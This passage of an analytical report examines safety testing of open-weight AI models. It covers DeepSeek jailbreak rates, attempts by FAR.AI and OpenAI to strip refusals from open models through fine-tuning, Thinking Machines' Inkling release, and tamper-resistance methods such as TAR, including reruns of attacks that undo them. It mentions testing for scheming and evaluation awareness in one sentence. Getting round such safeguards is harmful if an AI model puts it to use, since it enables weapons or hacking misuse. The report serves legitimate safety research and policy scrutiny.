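| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 | 79.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 | 83.8 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 | 71.2 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 | 78.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 |

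On this evidence, the original R1 was poor at hacking. It solved about one in six Cybench challenges, while GPT-5 solved nearly three in four. This is probably partly because R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and hacking tasks depend heavily on running software and reacting to the output. Guo and colleagues acknowledged the lack of tool use and said the training needed to fix it would not be hard to set up. The May update solved more than twice as many Cybench challenges as the original, so the results of a government test of R1 in January would have been out of date by June.

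CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also said the model advanced the frontier for open models, though the table only partly supports this for hacking. Kimi solved clearly more of CVE-Bench than any earlier open model, but on Cybench it tied with V3.1 and trailed gpt-oss.

The published Kimi findings cover capability and political censorship but include no jailbreak test. NIST also reported that a month after release, people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face only 10% as often as R1 at the same point. Low popularity reduces casual misuse but does little to stop a serious attacker, who needs only one copy.

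None of these scores measures help with biological or chemical weapons, and NIST's key findings on DeepSeek contain no such result either. The closest benchmark in the table is GPQA, which tests difficult scientific knowledge, but a model may do well on it and still be useless to someone doing laboratory work.

### The safety report in Nature

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, this time with a long safety report. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. The safety report deserves some credit for including several unflattering numbers.

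DeepSeek tested R1 both by itself, which is how people download it, and behind the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter checks each query against a list of keywords, sends any flagged conversation to V3 for review against written standards, and retracts the answer if V3 finds a violation. DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever combination of training and filtering each company had in place.

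For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in all. A version of GPT-4o judged the answers. DeepSeek checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments and found that they matched human ones more than 95% of the time. The company then combined the same questions with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o marked unsafe.

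| Model | Plain questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, open weights) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

Under a jailbreak, the downloadable R1 gave unsafe answers twenty times as often as the R1 on DeepSeek's website. It was also far easier to jailbreak than V3. Because R1 and V3 share a base model, something in R1's later training must account for the difference between them. The reasoning training that Cisco suspected is an obvious candidate, but the figures can't confirm it because DeepSeek also trained the two models differently to answer ordinary requests.

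Guo and colleagues concluded that R1 on its own has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is roughly true for plain questions, where R1's unsafe rate is 25.2% and GPT-4o's is 22.0%, but not with a jailbreak, where the rates are 85.9% and 30.4%. Guo and colleagues also wrote that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. It gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions with the filter, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any model they tested.

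DeepSeek also reported results on six public safety benchmarks. With its filter, R1 averaged 95.0%, slightly above o1 and GPT-4o, and Security Boulevard reported that DeepSeek's models had done slightly better than those rivals. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9%, the lowest in the comparison. The entire drop came from HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used, where R1's score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. DeepSeek attributed this to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 answered when it should have declined. If that explains most of the failures, the HarmBench score exaggerates the danger, because reproducing song lyrics does no serious harm.

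When DeepSeek hid R1's chain of reasoning and judged only the final answer, the unfiltered model's HarmBench safety score rose from 35% to 58%. In nearly a quarter of cases, the harmful material seems to have been only in the reasoning, which anyone running the downloaded model can read.

Guo and colleagues advised anyone offering a service built on R1 to add a similar filter. This is sensible advice for honest businesses, but a person who wants harmful answers will not install one.

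For most of the public benchmarks, DeepSeek took its figures from a Stanford University leaderboard as it stood in April 2025, three months after R1's weights were released, so at least some of the evaluation took place after the release. DeepSeek may also have run earlier checks without publishing them, but the results it published could not have informed the decision to release R1.

All of these tests measured whether R1 gives harmful answers. In their ethics statement, however, Guo and colleagues warned that R1's stronger reasoning could make a dangerous plan, such as one for manufacturing explosives, more feasible to carry out. They added that further training could undo the safeguards in a public model. The first warning is about dangerous capability and is worrying from the developer of a model already in circulation, but the safety report contains no test of it.

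### V3.2 and the transparency scores

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, a little over two months after the Nature paper, and described it as slightly behind the best American models. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the system card did not mention any safety testing before release. The newsletter acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private.

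After the Nature paper, DeepSeek's silence about V3.2's safety was harder to excuse as inexperience. The company had by then built a safety test set, a collection of jailbreaks and an automated judge. Running V3.2 through them would have taken little effort, and DeepSeek had already shown that it was willing to publish unfavorable results. It may have published the earlier safety report because of journal review, and V3.2 faced no comparable review before release. This is a guess, though it fits the order of events. If it is right, the Nature report is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's normal practice than admirers of its openness hoped.

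The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, awards a point for each item of information that DeepSeek makes public. DeepSeek got 4 of the 15 points for training data. It earned them by explaining where its synthetic data came from and what it was for, and by describing in general terms how and why it cleans its data. It got no points on the items for identifying its main data sources and its web crawler. The scores measure disclosure, not how dangerous a model is.

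In the entry on data cleaning, DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe someone's rights. The list does not mention detailed knowledge of pathogens or chemical weapons. It may be incomplete, but it gives no reason to think that DeepSeek kept such knowledge out of its models.

### Were the models too weak to be dangerous?

Defenders of these releases have a reasonable reply, and even critics grant part of it. Transformer judged V3.2 unlikely to be dangerous because it probably wasn't capable enough, and noted few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek models, apart from some reported cyberattacks. Put as an argument, the reply runs like this:

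1. How dangerous a model can be depends mainly on how capable it is.
2. DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best hosted American models.
3. Those American models had not yet enabled a catastrophe.
4. So DeepSeek's models were very unlikely to enable one, and testing them would have told nobody anything important.

The first half of the conclusion holds up well for hacking. Every DeepSeek model CAISI tested scored far below GPT-5 on both hacking benchmarks, and an attacker who wanted the strongest help had better options than R1. Better elicitation might have raised R1's scores, but its Cybench score would have had to more than quadruple to match GPT-5's.

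The gap was much smaller in scientific knowledge. On GPQA, R1 trailed Opus 4 by 6 points and V3.1 led it by half a point. According to Transformer, Anthropic (which makes Opus 4), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. GPQA covers physics as well as biology and chemistry and doesn't test practical laboratory work, so equal scores don't establish equal danger. But the scores make it unsafe to assume that DeepSeek was far behind in biology because it was behind in hacking. Premise 2 is true on average but doubtful in biology, the field that worried the American companies most.

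Premise 3 is weaker than it appears. The record of hosted models reflects their filters, monitoring and account bans as well as their abilities. A downloaded DeepSeek model of equal ability would have had none of those controls.

Further training can make an open-weight model more capable after its release. Security Boulevard reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, a figure that excludes the far larger cost of its base model. That training produced a model with a Codeforces rating of 2,029, compared with 1,134 for V3, the ordinary chat version of the same base model. DeepSeek then published the method. A well-funded group could do something similar in a field of its choice, starting from weights that had seemed harmless. Most groups lack the skill and data to do this, but the weights remain available to the few that have both.

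The step from "probably safe" to "not worth testing" is also a mistake. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that each of its releases is harmless and tests none of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten releases is dangerous is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Real errors are not independent, because a developer that is right about one model is probably right about a slightly stronger one, so 40% is too high for a run of similar models. But DeepSeek's Cybench score rose from 16.7% for R1 to 40.0% for V3.1 within the year, and DeepSeek V4 followed in 2026, so these models were not similar enough for confidence in R1 to carry over to V4.

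Transformer cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. That harm did not require a frontier model, which is another reason to doubt premise 1.

The reply is therefore a fair defence of how R1 turned out, at least on hacking, but it does little to justify releasing R1 without published tests, because most of the evidence for it comes from measurements that CAISI made after the weights were public. In January 2025, DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had tested and rated a medium risk for weapons of mass destruction. That claim made it reasonable to expect that R1 might deserve the same rating.

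## Testing open models with their safeguards removed

By mid-2025, few developers of open models had reported testing any version other than the one they released, although a hostile user will probably run an altered one. In July 2025, FAR.AI published software for measuring how much developers miss when they test only the released version. In August, OpenAI released an open model after trying to make a version of it as dangerous as possible.

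The case for testing altered models appears in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Much of the appeal of open models is that developers can extend their abilities, and a malicious party can use the same freedom to extend the harmful ones. OpenAI concluded that testers should try the changes such a party could feasibly make. A hostile user might remove the model's refusals and then teach it more about a dangerous subject. (DeepSeek promised in December 2026 to test its models without filters.)

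### How the safety gap grows with model size

FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the resulting change in "effective dangerous capabilities", which they estimate by multiplying two rates. The first is the share of 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model complies with. The second is its accuracy on a public set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that draw on related knowledge. This is the product $h = c \times s$ from the Heron example, with the multiple-choice score used as an estimate of $s$. The toolkit counts whichever of the four options the model rates most probable as its answer, so a refusal cannot lower this score.

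The tests covered Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion. As released, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, although the 70B version complied noticeably more often. After the refusal behavior was removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The table combines those scores with compliance rates of 5% and 95%, which are the study's rough limits, not each model's own figures.

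| Llama 3 model | Accuracy on biology questions | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The shipped models score 0.03 and 0.04, so a tester who looked only at them might conclude that size makes almost no difference to danger. The raw scores also understate the growth in knowledge, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scores about 40% and the largest about 80%.

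Dombrowski and colleagues used the product as a stand-in because they found no benchmark of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and they thought publishing one could itself be a security risk. The product may be too high, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. The researchers studied two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist retraining.

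Removing refusals can also damage a model. In the Llama tests, further training typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights directly without training, caused almost no loss. An attacker can therefore remove refusals with little loss of quality, especially from the large models that matter most.

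### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's open model in July 2025, saying that it needed more safety tests and that the weights could not be taken back once released. The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August in versions with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The same day, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how OpenAI had tested the larger version with its safeguards removed.

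They wanted to know whether a maliciously modified version could reach the level that OpenAI calls High in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. In biology, a model rated High gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI commits to sufficient safeguards for highly capable models, but most of its safeguards for hosted models stop working once a model is downloaded, so a High rating would have made an open release very hard to defend.

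Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which did little harm to its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, using web research and specialist questions that included spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and another for hacking, using 264 competition challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, because they judged the model to be far below the High level in that category and didn't expect modest extra training to change that.

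They compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, they also compared them with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to estimate what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by jailbreaking it. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's own biology tests.

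| Test | Human experts' mark | gpt-oss against the experts | gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: explaining what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher mark | Below both | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
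| TroubleshootingBench: the same task with unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Clearly better than the open rivals |

The first row is the best argument for testing altered models. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused every question, but after retraining it beat the experts.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web access.

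Retraining barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level competition challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and web access helped the model make progress in only 4% of cases. The model failed mostly through poor execution rather than lack of knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

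### Filtering the training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss from the start. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. (Others have studied stronger filtering as a safeguard in its own right.)

To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the cut. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After both were given the same training to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well, so the cut had no substantial effect that the tests could detect.

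Wallace and colleagues suggested that if removing the data barely weakened gpt-oss, an attacker who restores it may gain little. But they conceded that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's abilities further, and they didn't test this. The comparison with o4-mini is weak evidence either way, because the two models differ in more than their biology data. Halving a dataset is also a mild intervention, since the remaining half may contain many of the same facts.

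### Did OpenAI's verdict deserve trust?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cyber. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI built the model, chose most of the tests, set the threshold and decided that the model was below it. But it brought in outsiders to check the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. The changes included the new TroubleshootingBench and more training on protocol errors. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICLR also accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as a poster.

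The outside review was useful but narrow. METR (2025) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR counted that OpenAI had implemented eight of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not show them to METR.

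The verdict on gpt-oss depends on the verdict on o3, which was a close call. METR notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, missing it only on ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because no other test provided the same information. If OpenAI had dropped the test without replacing it, o3 would have beaten the baseline on every remaining test, and finding that gpt-oss was below o3 would have offered little reassurance.

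TroubleshootingBench also supports OpenAI's position, since o3 scores below the expert mark there too. However, that mark is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists' scores, which is roughly the third-best score, so one or two different recruits could have moved it noticeably.

**Later attackers may get more out of the same weights.** OpenAI responds that it used its own best training methods on a model that had already been trained extensively. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone looking for flaws in downloaded code, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

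These answers are good for August 2025 but less so for later years, because gpt-oss's main weakness in hacking was managing long tasks, and better software around a model can help with that. Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which more elaborate set-ups raised performance, and say that their own were simpler. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds. In OpenAI's defence, stronger open models will probably exist by the time anyone gets much better performance out of gpt-oss, so most attackers will have moved on.

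That defence relies on other companies' releases, as part of the original verdict did. OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk, an argument Meta had also used, and found that existing open models scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. It retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, which makes the finding more cautious because the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds. For example, if gpt-oss scored 30% after retraining and an untouched rival scored 28%, retraining the rival too would probably close or reverse the gap.

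The question of timing is harder to answer. When OpenAI began its testing, its main open comparison was R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the open frontier in biology. If OpenAI had finished earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance. DeepSeek had published no dangerous-capability results for R1 at its release, so OpenAI was comparing a carefully tested model with one released without such evidence.

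Wallace and colleagues raised the ratchet objection themselves and said that developers should also consider absolute risk. The decision to release gpt-oss therefore has to be justified by the absolute finding, that the model was below High.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so for hacking its decision to release the model rested on that comparison alone. In CAISI's later tests, gpt-oss clearly beat R1-0528 on both hacking benchmarks, so OpenAI may well have raised the best hacking ability among open models, although from a low level.

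Despite these faults, OpenAI's study is the most informative that any of these developers published alongside an open release. Critics can argue about ProtocolQA because OpenAI disclosed the test, the expert scores and the recommendations it rejected.

### Inkling and release in stages

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, followed part of this method a year later. It released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for an average prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company did not claim to have the strongest model available, and that it trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open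 models, including Kimi K2.5.

The company explained its safety testing in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which also covers a companion model, Inkling-Small. Its staff ran internal tests on weapons-related knowledge, hacking and general misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages that combined text, images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access:

- Scale AI looked for ordinary violations of the company's rules.
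- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was under evaluation.

Thinking Machines also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests. It reported that the altered versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable with existing open models. From all this, it concluded that releasing the two models was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed.

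Thinking Machines' account is better than no disclosure but considerably weaker than OpenAI's study. It describes removing refusals but doesn't describe training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. The company published no scores, so readers can't tell how close "comparable" was, and other developers can't use Inkling as a reference point. The account therefore does not count as published testing as defined here.

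The conclusion also depends almost entirely on the other open models available in July 2026. OpenAI could say that gpt-oss was below a level it had named in advance, however vaguely, but Thinking Machines states no such level for Inkling. It does say that matching existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

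For stronger models, the company proposes widening access in steps:

1. A limited group of users gets access through an API, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses first.
2. The public gets access that the company monitors, which shows what people try to do with the model.
3. Users can train the model further on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can study its internals.
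4. The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

The order of the steps can vary, and a model may stop at any of them. Thinking Machines points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences.

The third step can be abused, because customers can use such training to remove a hosted model's refusals, as FAR.AI's retraining tests showed. The provider can revoke their access only if it notices. Monitoring can also miss people who plan serious harm, because they have good reason to wait for the weights. Thinking Machines runs a service that offers this training, Tinker, and so has a commercial interest in recommending the step.

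Thinking Machines published Inkling's full weights on launch day, so the model did not go through these steps in public. The company justified this by saying that Inkling was behind the overall frontier. It also did not specify what evidence should move a model from one step to the next, how uncertainty should affect that choice or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping. Until that exists, a company could follow the proposal and still publish almost any model.

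### What a small developer could afford

OpenAI has not said what its study cost. It assumed an attacker with a budget of a million dollars or more, but may have spent less than that on computing itself. Other expenses are harder to cut. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists to set the expert baseline scores for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, used private questions developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and relied on training software it had built for its own reasoning models. A small company could not reproduce this work in a few months, even if it had the money.

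Most companies that can train a competitive model can also run the simpler test, which is to remove the model's refusals and repeat standard benchmarks. Dombrowski and colleagues ran theirs on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and their free software handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on such a machine. Renting one for a week would cost about $3,400, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour. Larger models need more hardware or extra engineering. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate code for a compressed version of the 405B Llama, and Inkling is more than twice that size.

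This takes little compute compared with training the model. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, and one per cent of that would run an eight-H100 machine for more than 15 weeks.

Cheap tests, such as public multiple-choice questions, can show that an altered model knows a lot about pathogens, but not whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. A small developer that gets a worrying score would need specialists to interpret it. SecureBio and FAR.AI already do such work for other companies, and a developer could hire them or share the cost with others. A developer whose altered model scores far below a thoroughly tested open model could reasonably stop at the cheap test, if somebody had published the stronger model's scores.

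Cost is therefore a fair excuse for a small laboratory to skip OpenAI's full procedure, but a poor one for Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It does not explain why any developer near the open frontier would skip the week of testing on a rented machine.

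## Safeguards built to survive modification, and how far developers used them

A developer can test its own model by retraining it to behave badly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the retrained model gets a worrying score, the developer can keep the weights private or look for a safeguard that still works after others have changed them. Researchers call that property *tamper resistance*. Some try to achieve it by training a finished model against simulated attacks, others by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

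Casper and colleagues found no mention of attack rehearsal in the documentation for the ten popular model families they reviewed. Only the documentation for IBM's Granite had more than a paragraph on choosing training data for safety. Whether developers left working safeguards unused depends on which safeguards worked, and when.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model learns most of what it knows in *pre-training*, by learning to predict the next word in trillions of words of text. The developer then trains it for much less time to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. This later training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that this training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. A little more training on a related task brings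 those abilities back.

That is why refusals are such a weak safeguard for open models. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a few steps of further training can remove them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.)

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the knowledge itself by training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. It has mostly failed in the same way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite several studies in which a few steps of hostile training undid it, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

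### Training a model against rehearsed attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to make unlearning last. TAR simulates a hostile user retraining the model, then adjusts the original weights so that such retraining recovers less of what was unlearned.

They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps. Someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could build an unprotected model anyway. They left out jailbreak prompts. The training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

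$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}).$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attacker has retrained them. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the retrained model still does badly on the hazardous material $D_{\text{TR}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over a set of simulated attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model, before any attack, handles the harmless text $D_{\text{retain}}$ much as it used to. The two $\lambda$ values are the weights given to these two goals. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted resistance to retraining four times as heavily as retention of harmless abilities.

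The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text. This safeguard doesn't need to be durable.
2. Copy the weights and retrain the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. Do this for several kinds of attack.
3. Work out how each retrained copy would have to change to become less sure of itself on hazardous text.
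4. Apply that change to the original weights, along with a correction that keeps harmless abilities close to where they started.
5. Go back to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

Tracing exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so in step 4 TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed shift and applies the correction as if the shift weren't there.

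Step 3 trains the model to be "less sure of itself", whereas an earlier approach trained it to be as wrong as possible after an attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried the earlier approach, the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly, so the attack was only delayed. Training for uncertainty kept the simulated attackers from making progress over their whole run.

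They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 attacks.

| Subject | Hazard score, original model | Hazard score, TAR | Hazard score, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
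|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the same attacks, models trained with the four other unlearning methods in the comparison scored between 61% and 66% on biology. Those methods had provided almost no protection, so TAR looked like a real advance.

But it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology case, after correcting for guessing, the model lost about 30% of its score on subjects unrelated to weapons. Few companies would release a model that had lost so much, particularly if their rivals didn't have to accept the same loss.

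A second version of TAR was meant to protect refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, but it worked less well. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Rerunning the attacks

Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, then tested TAR's durability. An earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of retraining and to most of 28 test attacks. Using the released biology model and the original code, Qi's team ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of a training run.

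Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, bringing the hazard score back to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts with each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so Tamirisa and colleagues had honestly reported the results of running each attack once. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and an attack that works only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

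Qi and colleagues found several other ways in which the testing had overstated the strength of the defence. Small changes to the retraining set-up made the attacks more reliable. Merely putting the questions in chat format raised the hazard score of the model's first released version from chance to above 45%, so it had kept more knowledge than the standard test showed. A second version fixed that but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

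In the most damaging experiment, Qi and colleagues largely restored the TAR model's hazard score by training it only on harmless biology text, which the method was supposed to leave alone. With RepNoise, another safeguard of the period, they found that 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Text that doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge can't put it back, so both methods seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Much of TAR's protection appeared to come from retraining becoming unstable in its first few steps, a problem that an attacker can avoid.

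Averaging across attacks also made the defence look stronger. TAR's biology score of 35.2% after attacks is roughly what it would be if four or five of the 26 attacks had fully restored the capability and the rest had restored none of it. The real results were less clear-cut, but an attacker needs only the most effective attack. The average therefore helps in comparing defences but is nearly useless for judging whether one is safe to rely on.

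Qi and colleagues suggested that developers describe safeguards the way safes are rated, by specifying the attack they withstand. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, without implying that it is impregnable. The current version of the TAR paper is closer to that standard, because it claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps and states that the protection varies with the attacker's method.

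Later reviews haven't changed that figure much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the finding of Casper and colleagues that the best such methods resist only several hundred steps of retraining in outside tests, while developers of defences often report thousands. Even several hundred may overstate how safe a model is. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, points out that people running their own copy of a model may not need to retrain it at all, because they can interfere with its prompts or internal activity using fewer resources.

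### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, instead trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

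The full filter works in two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from specialist papers. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, which takes almost no computation. A small classifier then reads the rest and classifies each as hazardous or ordinary biology. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

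The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pre-training document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total. These certainly included a lot of harmless science. A looser version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it kept about half of the flagged documents.

After filtering, the models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer on its own. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice, where a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public WMDP biology test, so they removed the questions that models could guess without knowing any biology.

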